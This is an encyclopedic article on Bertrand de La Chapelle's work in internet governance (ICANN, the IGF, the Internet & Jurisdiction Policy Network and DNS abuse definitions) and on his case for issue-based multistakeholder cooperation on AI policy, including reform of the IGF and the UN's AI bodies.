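# Bertrand de La Chapelle on extending multistakeholder internet governance to artificial intelligence

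## Bertrand de La Chapelle's career and the internet governance he worked in

Bertrand de La Chapelle (1958–2026) was a French engineer, diplomat and entrepreneur who spent more than twenty years building forums where governments, companies and civil society work out rules for the internet together. He later applied that experience to artificial intelligence. He favoured distributed governance, in which many bodies each handle part of a problem. He wanted each body to form around one defined issue and bring in whoever that issue concerns. He preferred this to a single AI treaty or national rules alone.

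The idea came out of internet governance. In that field, a private corporation makes some of the most important decisions, and much of the useful work happens informally between it and a UN forum that makes no decisions. De La Chapelle worked in all three settings.

### Career

Bertrand de La Chapelle held degrees from the École Polytechnique (1978), Sciences Po (1983) and the École Nationale d'Administration, the school for senior French civil servants (1986), according to *Bertrand de La Chapelle*, a biography from the Datasphere Initiative, the last organisation he co-founded. He became a diplomat in 1986 and joined the office of the minister for Europe a year later, according to *Bertrand de La Chapelle, Gründer des Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, ist gestorben*, in the German trade newsletter Domain Brief. He then co-founded Virtools, which made interactive 3D software, and ran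 it from 1994 to 1998. The French design-software company Dassault Systèmes bought Virtools in 2005.

In 1998 he returned to the foreign ministry to run a new unit for information technology. Pierre Bonis joined the unit in 2001 and later became head of the non-profit association that runs the .fr domain. In Afnic's *Bertrand de la Chapelle, une incarnation de la gouvernance de l'internet* (2026), Bonis described the unit as a mission in the literal sense, because its staff had to travel, listen and get strangers talking to each other. Its first major event was the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. De La Chapelle took part from 2002 onwards, and Bonis remembered him there first as a diplomat and then as a representative of civil society. De La Chapelle also directed WSIS-online, a collaborative platform, according to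 his CircleID author profile, *Bertrand de La Chapelle*.

He returned to government from 2006 to 2010 as France's special envoy for the information society. While in that post, he was also a vice-chair of the committee through which governments advise ICANN, the corporation that coordinates domain names. He sat on ICANN's board from 2010 to 2013. Murphy (2026), in *Former ICANN director Bertrand de La Chapelle dies*, recalled two awkward issues from that period, the programme to introduce new domain endings and the dispute over .xxx.

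In 2012 he and Paul Fehlinger founded the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, which he led as executive director. The *Statement of Condolence* (2026) from CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, calls him a key figure in the success of NETmundial, a 2014 internet governance meeting in São Paulo, and of its 2024 sequel. Condolence notices tend to be generous, and this one gives no details of his work on either meeting. His last post was chief vision officer of the Datasphere Initiative, which works on data governance and on regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings for testing a technology against existing or planned rules. He died in Paris on 26 August 2026, aged 67.

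### A body that decides and a forum that discusses

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. Companies called registries run endings such as .org, and others called registrars sell individual names under them. ICANN's power comes from its contracts with both, because a rule written into those contracts binds every company that signs, wherever it is based.

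That power has clear limits. Country endings such as .fr often follow rules that reflect national law. ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC, 2021) pointed out that several of the parties who matter most in fighting abuse fall outside ICANN's policy process. Governments advise ICANN but do not run it. People now describe the arrangement as multistakeholder, meaning that governments, companies, technical experts and civil society all take part in making the rules. The Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024) notes that ICANN's founders never used the word and often spoke of "privatization". *Multistakeholderism*, a comparative study that takes three of its cases from internet governance, found that the field often falls short of its own rhetoric.

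Participants at WSIS disagreed over who should govern the internet. Some governments wanted multilateral governance, in which states negotiate the rules among themselves, usually in a treaty or an intergovernmental body. They objected that, in 2005, the United States was the only government with a part in authorising changes to the root zone file, the master list of domain endings. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), which the UN Secretary-General had set up between the two halves of the summit, listed this first among the problems it identified. The summit left open the choice between multilateral and multistakeholder governance. In its closing document, the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society*, governments wrote that international management of the internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", and a few paragraphs later asked for a multistakeholder approach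 "as far as possible, at all levels".

They did agree to create the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an open yearly UN meeting. The working group had found no global forum where all the parties could discuss internet policy, and had recommended one in which they would meet on an equal footing. The Tunis Agenda gives the IGF twelve tasks, among them to discuss public policy, help people exchange good practice, identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". It also sets limits: the forum has no oversight function, replaces no existing institution, has a non-binding process and stays out of technical operations. Later proposals to reform the forum start from these limits. The UN's twenty-year review of WSIS made the IGF permanent, as the Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* reported. The General Assembly adopted the outcome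 by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*.

De La Chapelle thought the IGF's discussions were useful. After the 2012 forum, which drew 1,600 people from 100 countries, he wrote on CircleID that discussions among governments about the internet and sovereignty "easily spiral into ideological infighting", and that several sessions at the forum had shown a more responsible way to handle the subject. But even a good IGF session produces no decisions for anyone to carry out, and ICANN can act only on names and only through its contracts. Neither is an obvious place to settle a dispute that involves a foreign court, a hosting company and a police force.

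### The 2005 definition

The working group's other task was to define "internet governance". Its 40 members came from governments, companies and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. The group defined internet governance as governments, the private sector and civil society, each in its own role, making and applying common rules for the internet. Governments adopted the group's wording almost unchanged in Tunis, and the 2025 review reaffirmed it.

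Governance covers "development and application", so it includes carrying out rules as well as writing them. A registrar that suspends a fraudulent domain is governing in this sense, just as the officials who drafted the policy were.

The definition lists governments, the private sector and civil society together as those who govern the internet. Accepting it means accepting that companies and campaigners take part in governing and do more than lobby those who govern. It does not list engineers and academics separately; the Tunis Agenda treats them as contributors within the other groups.

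These actors produce "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes". Very little of that has to be law, so a voluntary code or an agreed form for reporting phishing would qualify. On a strict reading of "shared", one country's statute or one company's terms of service would not count as internet governance until others adopted it.

Internet governance covers whatever shapes the "evolution and use" of the internet. That includes much more than domain names and IP addresses, and the Working Group on Internet Governance explicitly added security and development.

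Most of the later argument is about the remaining phrase, "in their respective roles", because the definition does not say what the roles are. Governments gave one answer in the next paragraph of the Tunis Agenda. They wrote that policy authority over public policy issues "is the sovereign right of States", while companies have an important role in technical and economic matters and civil society has one "especially at community level". On that reading, everyone contributes, but states rank above the others because they decide whatever counts as public policy.

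The working group's lists divide the roles less strictly. Treaty-making and oversight appear only under governments, and self-regulation only under industry. But developing best practices appears under all three groups, arbitration and dispute resolution appear under both governments and companies, and companies are supposed to contribute to drafting national laws. The working group added that interests, roles and participation would vary by issue and sometimes overlap. The internet governance scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter went further. In a passage that *Use and Abuse of MSism* (2013) quotes, he took the phrase as a rejection of any central authority, with a place for every group in a network of shared duties.

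Both readings fit the text, which is probably why so many governments could sign it. As a result, somebody still has to work out who does what for each problem, and de La Chapelle's network was an attempt to do that.

### The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network

A web page can be lawful where its author lives and criminal where someone reads it, and the company that could disable its address may be based in a third country. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network set out to bring the parties to such conflicts together. Its stated aim was legal interoperability, which means enabling different legal systems to work together on cross-border cases without making their laws identical. By its own count in *DNS Level Action to Address Abuses* (2021), the network had engaged more than 400 organisations since 2012 from six groups: governments, internet companies, technical operators, civil society,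 universities and international organisations.

Domain Brief lists three work programmes and three global conferences, in Paris (2016), Ottawa (2018) and Berlin (2019). In 2021 the network published two toolkits, one on cross-border access to electronic evidence and one on abusive domain names. De La Chapelle presented both to a committee of the International Trademark Association (INTA, 2021). The results of the work on domain names are the easiest to trace.

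Nobody agreed on what "DNS abuse" was, or how much of it registries and registrars should police. The stakes are high because a registry that receives a complaint about one page cannot remove that page. It can only disable the entire domain, which also takes down email and every other service under that name, as SSAC explained.

*Achieving Multi-Stakeholder Progress on DNS Abuse* (de La Chapelle and Francis, 2022) describes how the method began by narrowing the question. More than 200 participants in Ottawa agreed on the objective of identifying the conditions under which an operator might act against a domain without the registrant's consent. A contact group of some fifty people from operators, governments, police, civil society and academia then worked on this year after year. The organisers wanted those with the power to act and those who would be affected, and did not try to include everyone.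 By their own account, they spent the first three years mostly on building trust.

The group split the problem again, into technical abuse and content abuse. Technical abuse meant malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting users to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of these. Content abuse meant illegal or harmful material on a website. The members broadly agreed that operators should deal with technical abuse, and they set content abuse aside. More than fifteen documents followed, including a guide to help operators decide when to act, a guide to the checks that a complainant should make first, and a workflow for phishing and malware. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *New I&J Outcomes Map Reporting and Action to Address Abuse* describes that workflow as a map of the "respective roles" of complainants, registrars and registries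 and the order in which they deal with each other. Diplomats had left the meaning of "respective roles" open in 2005, and the workflow specified it for one problem and these three kinds of actor.

Others did adopt the work. De La Chapelle and Francis credited the definitions with laying the ground for the DNS Abuse Framework, a voluntary code of leading registries and registrars. They wrote as the network's own directors, but there is support from elsewhere. SSAC drew most of the text of its definitions from that code and from the network's document, and said that its report owed a significant debt to the idea of legal interoperability. A 2021 guide for registries, *DNS Abuse RY Choice of Action* (2021), refers readers to the network's explanation of the technical options. The operator of .org created a DNS Abuse Institute in 2021, and the DNS Abuse Institute's *Community Activity on DNS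 Abuse* (2024) states that its definition came from the network. The institute also built a central tool for reporting abuse, which de La Chapelle and Francis said followed the network's blueprint. (They also said that members of the contact group helped to start the institute, so it is not a wholly independent witness.)

The most consequential step came in 2024, when ICANN amended its contract with registrars to include the five-part definition. ISPCP (2025), which represents internet service providers within ICANN, traces the definition to SSAC's report. On the network's behalf, De La Chapelle had urged adoption of the amendments. Some fifty volunteers had worked on the definition, which passed through an industry code and an advisory committee before it became part of binding contracts.

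The network's contribution to this is less clear than the sequence suggests. Com Laude's *DNS Abuse History* (2019) found nearly the same list of abuses, and the same line between technical and content abuse, in the report of an earlier ICANN working group. SSAC likewise noted that ICANN had used working definitions for more than a decade. The network did not invent the categories, but it can fairly claim to have produced wording that operators were willing to use, and procedures to go with it. SSAC also found some of the definitions limited and warned that no fixed list would keep up with new kinds of abuse. Adoption shows that operators found the work useful, but it does not show that phishing has decreased.

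The network had no power to put its results into practice, and de La Chapelle and Francis said that it did not want to. A voluntary process attracts operators who already want to behave well, while abusers, as SSAC observed, look for the providers with the laxest enforcement. A voluntary code does not reach those providers. ICANN's contracts did, and anyone who wants to repeat the exercise for AI would need to say what would serve the same purpose as those contracts.

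The agreement also covered the easier half of the subject, technical abuse such as botnets, which no participant was going to defend. Content is harder because national laws differ more on it, and in 2022 de La Chapelle and Francis were only beginning to approach it, cautiously by their own account. They held that the domain name system is generally the wrong place to deal with content, and planned to look for criteria for the exceptions. Industry has also mostly kept to technical abuse. A Lawfare article describes newer initiatives, including the institute's, as focused on malware, phishing and botnets, and calls best practices for website content abuse a critical remaining aim.

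## Why he favoured cooperation by issue over a single treaty or national rules alone

De La Chapelle set out the theory behind his network's work in a short article, *Conflicts of laws about the Internet and "legal interoperability"* (2020). The article does not mention AI, but it contains most of the reasoning he later applied to it.

### Territorial law and cross-border interactions

States make laws for their own territories. This worked while few interactions crossed borders, because governments could treat those few as exceptions, but online interactions routinely cross borders. *Jurisdiction on the Internet* (de La Chapelle and Fehlinger, 2016) lists four things that can each give a country a claim over an online act: the location of the user, the location of the servers, the company's place of incorporation, and the registrar or registry that supplied the domain name. These can be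 in four different countries.

Governments under pressure at home then act alone. Some extend their laws abroad; de La Chapelle cited the US Cloud Act and the EU's data protection regulation. Others reimpose borders online by blocking sites or requiring companies to keep citizens' data inside the country. De La Chapelle and Fehlinger called the result a legal arms race and compared it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player makes a sensible choice and all of them end up worse off.

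The 2020 article also counts private rules among the conflicting sources of law. A large platform's terms of service govern more people than most states do, and Facebook had set up an appeals body, the Oversight Board. De La Chapelle admitted that he lacked the concepts and tools to discuss conflicts between such different sources of law. He was sure only that reimposing territorial borders on the network would not resolve them.

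He opened the article with a survey from his own network. Of the experts surveyed, 95% expected cross-border legal problems online to get worse within three years, and only 15% thought the right institutions existed. The experts a jurisdiction network surveys probably already consider jurisdiction a problem, so these figures are weak evidence of how serious it was.

### Society as a hypergraph

De La Chapelle thought human society has the structure of a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of points rather than only two, so a single link can stand for a whole group. A person belongs at once to a nationality, an employer, a faith and any number of online groups, all of which have rules of some kind.

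Take four people. Ana and Bruno are Brazilian, Chloé is French and Dev is Indian. Ana and Chloé live in Portugal, Ana and Dev work for the same firm, and all four use the same social platform. The groups are:

- nationality: {Ana, Bruno}, {Chloé}, {Dev}
- residence in Portugal: {Ana, Chloé}
- employer: {Ana, Dev}
- platform: {Ana, Bruno, Chloé, Dev}

A political map shows only people's nationality and perhaps their residence. If Ana posts something about Dev that he considers defamatory, Indian law, Portuguese law, the firm's code of conduct and the platform's terms could all apply. Portuguese law outranks the firm's code in Portugal, but neither Portuguese nor Indian law outranks the other.

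De La Chapelle proposed legal interoperability. TCP/IP, the set of protocols that carries internet traffic, lets networks of different designs exchange data without being rebuilt. He wanted "protocols of governance" that would do the same for systems of rules. In the example, India and Portugal would keep their own defamation laws but share with the platform a procedure that sets out what a complaint must contain, how the recipient checks that it is genuine, and where Ana can appeal. In 2016, he and Fehlinger had drawn up a similar list for requests to remove content, seize domain names or hand over user data. They started with procedure because they thought countries would not give up laws that express their national identity, and because agreeing on procedure builds trust for the harder arguments.

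He wrote that sovereignty stays unchanged inside national borders and that the new approach applies only when an effect crosses a border. He compared this to physics, where Newton's laws still hold at ordinary speeds and relativity is needed at very high ones. In a 2016 post for the Council on Foreign Relations, de La Chapelle and Fehlinger wrote that most everyday online interactions involve several jurisdictions at once. If so, sovereignty stays unchanged for rather little of what happens online, and the physics comparison makes the concession to states sound larger than it is.

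### Two kinds of fragmentation

"Fragmentation" can mean either the splitting of the network or the multiplication of incompatible rules and forums. De La Chapelle opposed the first. He and Fehlinger warned that filtering by location might push the bodies that hand out IP addresses into allocating them by territory, which could complicate routing. They also thought forcing a country's traffic through a few national gateways could make the network less resilient.

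He was much more relaxed about having many rules and forums. His model was the set of bodies that run the internet's infrastructure. The Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium write technical standards, five regional registries distribute addresses, and ICANN coordinates names. Each has its own procedures, and nobody is in charge of them all. He took a similar view of the regulatory sandboxes that governments use for AI. At a December 2024 session, *Unlocking sandboxes for people and the planet*, he heard how differently European and East Asian governments run these sandboxes and compared them to democracies, which can all have a parliament and a supreme court but arrange them very differently.

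De La Chapelle objected to rules that cannot coexist. He and Fehlinger borrowed a test from Kant: a country should not adopt a measure that would do harm if every country adopted it. Requiring data to be stored locally fails this test because many small and developing countries could not host the data centres, and only large companies could afford to comply everywhere.

The two men wrote the test for the internet, but it extends easily to AI. A law requiring companies to label AI-generated images passes the test, since every country could have one. A law requiring that any AI model used in a country also be trained there fails. The labelling law also shows a gap in the test, because 190 countries could each adopt a harmless law and end up with 190 incompatible labels, so somebody still has to coordinate them.

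### The argument applied to AI

Carried over to AI, the case has four premises:

1. National rules alone collide, or miss effects that cross borders.
2. A single comprehensive treaty is slow and leaves out actors whose cooperation it needs.
3. Groups formed around one defined issue can act sooner.
4. The results of those groups have to be compatible.

This account is a reconstruction. De La Chapelle's remarks on AI in 2024 and 2025 address the speed of governance and how to get opposed parties to work together. The claims about conflicting national laws and compatible results are extrapolated from his work on the internet and data.

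#### National rules

Others have argued directly that national rules alone are not enough for AI. AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, and many operate online. An article in Just Security notes that their harms can therefore easily cross borders, and concludes that countries can hardly manage them by national action alone. *AI Agents Across the Atlantic* adds that depending on foreign models, cloud services and data centres makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, and finds that neither EU nor US law covers the problem completely.

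A Digital Watch newsletter takes the opposite view, citing the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who argued that the internet needs no special law, just as the horse needed none, because existing legal principles can handle it. The newsletter adds that digital technology has made geography more important, with states asserting jurisdiction over data. This is consistent with de La Chapelle's argument, which starts from the conflicts that arise when states assert their laws across borders. Easterbrook's point is a stronger objection to the remedy. Since courts have long dealt with cross-border disputes under ordinary law, anyone proposing new bodies for AI has to show where the courts fall short.

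A second reply is that companies should live with the collision. *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that incompatible national AI rules are the new reality and that the companies that learn to navigate them will shape AI's future. That may be good advice for a company with a large legal department, but De La Chapelle and Fehlinger had noted that start-ups struggled to handle requests from many governments, while the biggest internet platforms could afford to. The advice also doesn't help a person harmed by a foreign AI system.

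#### A single treaty

The 2016 paper used the Budapest Convention on cybercrime as its main example of how slowly treaties are made. Formal negotiations took four years, but getting the subject onto the agenda had taken more than a decade. Some countries then refused to join because they had not helped to draft it. Treaties between pairs of countries do not solve the problem either. Covering every pair among 190 countries would require 17,955 treaties, and de La Chapelle and Fehlinger reported that a request under an existing one took months at best and sometimes two years.

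In *A Constitutional Moment for the IGF*, a 2025 post on CircleID, De La Chapelle cited AI as a subject that the IGF had quickly put on its schedule. He contrasted this with multilateral processes, where governments must agree before they can take up a topic. His comparison is about how quickly discussions start, and it does not show that an open forum finishes them any faster.

He also objected that governments alone represent everyone in an intergovernmental negotiation. De La Chapelle and Fehlinger argued on practical grounds that people who have to carry out rules are more likely to do so quickly if they helped write them.

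A binding AI treaty now exists, which weakens the suggestion that pursuing one is futile. According to the Council of Europe's *OECD-African Union (AU) Artificial Intelligence (AI) Dialogue* (2024), the council's convention obliges its parties to provide remedies, procedural safeguards and a framework for managing risk. A voluntary group cannot promise anyone a legal remedy. The convention covers both public and private use of AI, and a conference of the parties will oversee it. At a session on the convention, which Digital Watch reported in *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights*, the US official Allison Peters praised it for harmonising different national approaches while letting companies innovate.

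De La Chapelle and Fehlinger opposed waiting for one all-embracing treaty before doing anything else, but they did not reject treaties as such. They called their approach an extension of cooperation between states, and wrote that a treaty could later take up standards that a multistakeholder group had developed.

#### Groups formed around an issue

They wanted groups organised by issue because each topic concerns different organisations, and often different people inside the same organisation. Within one government, a police officer who needs evidence from abroad and a trade negotiator have little reason to attend the same meeting. In 2020 de La Chapelle hoped for "permissionless policy initiatives", by analogy with how anyone can launch an internet service without asking first.

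At the 2024 session, he described how sandboxes for AI could turn complaints between governments and companies into a shared problem. Governments complain that companies do not behave as they should, and companies complain that governments regulate badly. He wanted them to consider together whether existing rules fit the new technology and whether to change them. He and Fehlinger had recommended the same reframing for internet disputes in 2016.

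It is less certain that such groups act sooner. The definition of DNS abuse that his network helped to produce entered ICANN's contracts twelve years after the network began, which is not obviously faster than the Budapest Convention. However, the network published usable proposals much earlier, in 2018 and 2019. Such groups can therefore act sooner in producing something for willing organisations to try, but it is doubtful that they do so in producing anything binding.

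AI also makes it harder to find willing organisations. According to Digital Watch's *Laying the foundations for AI governance*, former Greek prime minister George Papandreou said one obstacle to governing AI was the concentration of power in technology companies that resist regulation. At a 2025 IGF session on what AI can learn from the internet, Alejandro Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would "come together and agree to limit themselves in some way". William Drake warned at the same session that the existence of a technology and its problems does not prove that anyone wants international governance of it. Digital Watch's *Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025) reports that speakers suggested concentrating on the points where AI meets the internet, where the need and the incentives may be clearer.

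The comparison with domain names supports Pisanty, because registrars had to give up little, in principle, when they agreed to act against botnets, while a limit on what an AI company may build could take away its main product. A group organised by issue might well get competing companies to agree on a common way to report incidents. Getting them to stop developing something would be harder, and de La Chapelle's method includes no means of forcing them.

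Multiplying groups also favours those who can pay to attend. A company with a policy department can send someone to every meeting, while a small ministry or charity has to choose between them. Renaissance Numérique (2024) lists barriers to civil society participation among the problems of AI governance. De La Chapelle and Fehlinger wanted a neutral secretariat and wide geographic membership from the start. Those conditions help decide who is invited, but they don't cover the cost of travel and staff time. Having several groups also allows a party that dislikes the answer in one forum to take the question to another.

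#### Compatible results and the internet as a model

The fourth premise depends most on the comparison with the internet. At the 2025 session, published by the IGF as *Bridging Internet and AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, Luca Belli quoted an earlier remark by Vint Cerf, co-designer of the internet's basic protocols, that the internet and AI are "two different beasts". Belli said that the internet's architecture is open, decentralised and interoperable, while AI is often proprietary and opaque, and very few companies can supply it. The difference matters because a network must use the shared protocols to join the internet, whereas an AI model can work well without being compatible with any other model.

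Cerf's partial answer was that developers are writing standards that let AI agents communicate and share a well-defined context, which may create some pressure towards compatibility. But the standards do not determine which country's law applies when an agent does damage.

De La Chapelle distinguished governance *of* the internet, meaning its protocols, addresses and names, from governance *on* the internet, meaning what people do with it. He thought the first had worked well and the second had barely begun. Much of AI policy concerns what people do with a technology, so internet governance has its strongest record on the problems least like those of AI. At the session, Andrew Campling suggested learning from the failures of social media regulation instead. Renata Mielli, who coordinates Brazil's internet steering committee, reviewed the committee's ten internet principles and thought that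 some, such as human rights and interoperability, carry over to AI, but that network neutrality does not. Sorting the lessons in this way seems more useful than accepting or rejecting the whole comparison.

### Networked and binding alternatives

In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), written for Brookings, an American think tank, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues took a position close to de La Chapelle's. They argued that only networked and distributed cooperation can respond to the pace of AI, and they opposed consolidating it. Specialists at a later discussion, summarised in Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026), agreed that having many separate rules and forums can cause trouble unless someone deliberately maps and coordinates them. They also described disclosure as the foundation of voluntary frameworks. According to the Datasphere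 Initiative's *Advancing Global AI Governance* (2025), Amanda Craig of Microsoft had earlier complained at a Paris side event, which de La Chapelle closed, that the spread of frameworks across sectors and countries was making governance more complex. She asked for common practices that would work across them.

The French think tank Ifri (2025) wanted more unity. It warned of the "balkanization" of AI governance and urged governments to agree on a shared vision, with a framework flexible enough to follow technical change. Ifri and de La Chapelle both wanted rules that can adapt, but Ifri treated variety as a large part of the problem, while de La Chapelle was willing to keep different systems as long as they could work together. Experience with cybersecurity offers some support for both views. The Paris Peace Forum's *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025) lists both consensus-driven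 structures and smaller, targeted formats among the achievements of two decades of international cyber policy, and slowness among its problems.

### A service built, hosted and used in three countries

Suppose a company in country A builds an AI system that ranks job applicants. A cloud provider in country B runs it, and employers in country C use it. A blind applicant in C keeps getting rejected and suspects the system is the reason. To investigate, the regulator in C needs the records of her applications, which are in B, and the results of the developer's tests, which are in A.

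Under national rules alone, the regulator can fine the employer or ban the system, but it may be unable to get either set of records, because the law in B could forbid the cloud provider from giving personal data to a foreign authority. A comprehensive treaty could require all three countries to cooperate, but it would not help the applicant until they had negotiated and joined it.

De La Chapelle's approach would bring together the regulators, developers, cloud providers, employers and disability groups concerned with automated hiring. They would agree on what records a developer keeps, what a foreign regulator must show to see them, who replies and how the applicant can appeal. De La Chapelle and Fehlinger drew up much the same list for internet companies, though for a different kind of record. C would keep its own discrimination law, and the three governments could write the procedure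 into their own rules.

The procedure works if everyone accepts that the regulator's question is fair. It helps less if the law in A allows the treatment that the law in C forbids, because the developer can send every record and still refuse to change the system. It does nothing if the developer stays out of the group and A's government is willing to allow that. C can then keep the system off its own market, but it cannot make the developer build a different one.

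## His views on the IGF, the Global Digital Compact and the UN's AI bodies

De La Chapelle thought the IGF could be where people notice an issue and find one another, which they have to do before they can form a group around it. In 2024 and 2025 he argued repeatedly that the IGF needed reorganising before it could serve this purpose.

### A constitution for the IGF

The IGF had operated under temporary mandates since its first meeting in 2006. As the UN's twenty-year review of WSIS approached, most of the forum's supporters asked for a longer or permanent mandate. De La Chapelle thought this was too little. In a CircleID post after the June 2025 forum, he called the IGF the only institutional innovation in internet governance in twenty years and described a plain extension of its mandate as "totally insufficient".

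His complaints were mostly practical. The secretariat had too few people and too little money to do much beyond organising the annual event. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), the appointed advisers who plan the programme, lacked the authority of a proper programme committee. The forum had to find a new host every year and had needed an emergency rescue three times. Hardly anyone used the many ideas in its reports.

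De La Chapelle wanted a review in 2026 to begin with the IGF's mandate. The Tunis Agenda's short list of tasks mixes the forum's functions, topics and outputs. He thought this brevity had helped the forum to grow, but people still disagreed about what it was for. He placed it between an annual conversation and a negotiating body, and gave it the two jobs of setting the agenda and framing issues. In the hiring example, setting the agenda would mean getting foreign regulators' access to AI test records onto a programme before governments had agreed to discuss it. Framing would mean describing the problem in terms that the regulator, the developer and the blind applicant could all recognise. Once the review had settled the forum's function, it could decide on topics and outputs.

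The review would also produce a charter setting out the powers of the secretariat and the MAG, the role of the working groups that operate between annual meetings, minimum rules for the more than 175 national and regional IGFs, and how independent the forum would be from the UN.

Finally, he wanted defined links between the IGF and other processes. The IGF would feed its discussions into intergovernmental bodies, give those bodies a place to report on their work, and let them hold consultations through the national and regional forums. He wrote that neither side was doing this systematically.

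De La Chapelle held that the IGF could not get stronger without more funding, and that new funding depended on a clearer path for the organisation. Anriette Esterhuysen, a former chair of the MAG, agreed in a comment under the post. She added that the forum had tended to grow by adding activities when it should have strengthened its core.

The post does not say how a reformed IGF should handle AI.

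### From a consultation to a working group

An earlier version of the plan appears in Digital Watch's *Main Session 4* (2024), a record of a session at the December 2024 forum in Riyadh. De La Chapelle said the IGF was caught in a "catch-22" because it could not fulfil its potential without resources, or attract resources without a vision of what it wanted to achieve. He admitted that he did not know how to reform the IGF, but suggested asking every national and regional IGF what the new mandate should be and how to organise the discussion.

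By the following June he wanted a single multistakeholder group, modelled on the Working Group on Internet Governance, to do the work in 2026. At a reunion of the Working Group's members, recorded in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #79 Wgig+20 Glancing Backward and Looking Forward* (2025), he explained that he admired how it had presented different options when its members disagreed, instead of weakening the text until everyone could accept it. Its report had offered four models for governing the internet.

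He asked the veterans whether a similar group should take up the IGF's future. Kleinwächter said yes. He expected governments to fail to agree in December, and thought negotiators who can't agree should hand the open questions to a working group. Raúl Echeberría, another former member, also liked the idea. Drake instead wanted a group to work out how internet governance, data governance and AI governance relate to each other. Drake's group would probably have been more useful for AI, because a charter for the IGF would not settle which AI problems belong there.

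De La Chapelle was happy for the IGF to become permanent, but he cared more about what it would become. Digital Watch's summary of the Riyadh session lists him among those who wanted a permanent IGF, but in the transcript he said only that a new mandate mattered more than renewal. On 25 June 2025, according to the IGF's *Open Forum #15 Building bridges for WSIS Plus a multistakeholder dialogue* (2025), he wholeheartedly supported making the IGF permanent and added that this was not enough. A day later, in a session captioned by the IGF (2025), he told its Leadership Panel that he did "not care that much" how permanent it was.

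At the same session he called the IGF a "sandbox for the UN". Regulatory sandboxes relax some rules so that people can experiment, and he thought the IGF relaxed the UN's rules on who may speak and what may go on the agenda. He said international organisations usually lose four or five years before they address a new subject, though he gave no example to support the figure. He warned that bringing the IGF further under normal UN procedures would destroy its advantage.

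Lise Fuhr, a member of the Leadership Panel, agreed that the forum should remain a sandbox but wanted more concrete measures of its progress. Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, called the idea interesting and compared it to a "policy incubator". De La Chapelle had asked the panel to help set up the 2026 group, but neither Fuhr nor Gill promised to do so.

He returned to funding at a workshop on strengthening the IGF. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *WS #173 Action Oriented Solutions to Strengthen the IGF*, he argued that companies are reluctant to fund a body that makes no decisions and whose expected results are unclear. Byron Holland, who runs Canada's domain registry, said at the same workshop that private companies had been withdrawing from the IGF for years. This fits de La Chapelle's diagnosis, though a clearer mandate might not bring them back,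 since a company can understand what a forum does and still see no reason to fund it.

### The Global Digital Compact and the AI bodies

Meanwhile, the UN was building separate institutions for AI. In October 2023 the Secretary-General appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which could only make recommendations. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments included both in the Global Digital Compact, a legally non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI that they adopted in September 2024.

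ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the relevant text, which calls for a multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with balanced geographic representation, to assess the technology's impacts, risks and opportunities. The text also calls for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments and other stakeholders.

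| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do | How non-state actors take part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory body (2023–2024) | 39 people chosen by the Secretary-General | Make recommendations | People from companies, universities and civil society served as individuals |
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Assess evidence and report yearly, without prescribing policy | Experts could apply through an open call and serve as individuals |
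| Global Dialogue | Governments and other stakeholders | Discuss AI governance, without power to make binding rules | They join the discussions, on terms that governments negotiated |

Campaigners and governments argued over how much control governments should have. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation, welcomed a draft that proposed a fully multistakeholder dialogue and an independent committee to help oversee the choice of panel members, but called the next draft a "clear regression". In the final arrangement, the Secretary-General proposes the panel's members and the General Assembly appoints them, so governments make the final decision. According to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, the assembly established the dialogue in August 2025 and formally launched it on 25 September. It scheduled the first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026.

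De La Chapelle does not mention the compact, the panel or the dialogue in his post or in his remarks on the IGF's future. He liked open agendas and mixed participation, but inferring his opinion of any of the three from that would be guesswork.

The origins of the Global Digital Compact bear on his claim that the IGF can set agendas. Jorge Cancio, a Swiss official, said in Riyadh that the IGF had helped to start the process seven years earlier by recommending a high-level discussion of digital cooperation. At the 2025 reunion, Jimson Olufuye of the Africa ICT Alliance instead traced the process to a UN working group that failed to reach consensus in January 2018, a few months before the Secretary-General set up a panel on digital cooperation. If Cancio was right, the IGF got a subject onto the UN's agenda, and governments then took until 2024 to reach an agreement.

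### Who may set the agenda

Governments can claim to act for a whole population, but IGF participants chose to come or were sent by their employers, and nobody elected them to decide what the world should discuss. A panellist at the open forum on 25 June raised a similar objection, saying that private philanthropists had defined priorities at the World Health Organization and that agendas should go through democratic processes that put people's interests first.

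De La Chapelle's general position partly answers this. He said at the reunion that the IGF was not supposed to make decisions, so governments would keep their authority to make law. But choosing which problems get attention and how to describe them is also a form of power. Avri Doria, a member of the original working group, told the same session that people should stop pretending the IGF was bottom-up, because those who control it decide which points participants can argue about. Giving the MAG more authority, as de La Chapelle wanted, would make its membership matter even more.

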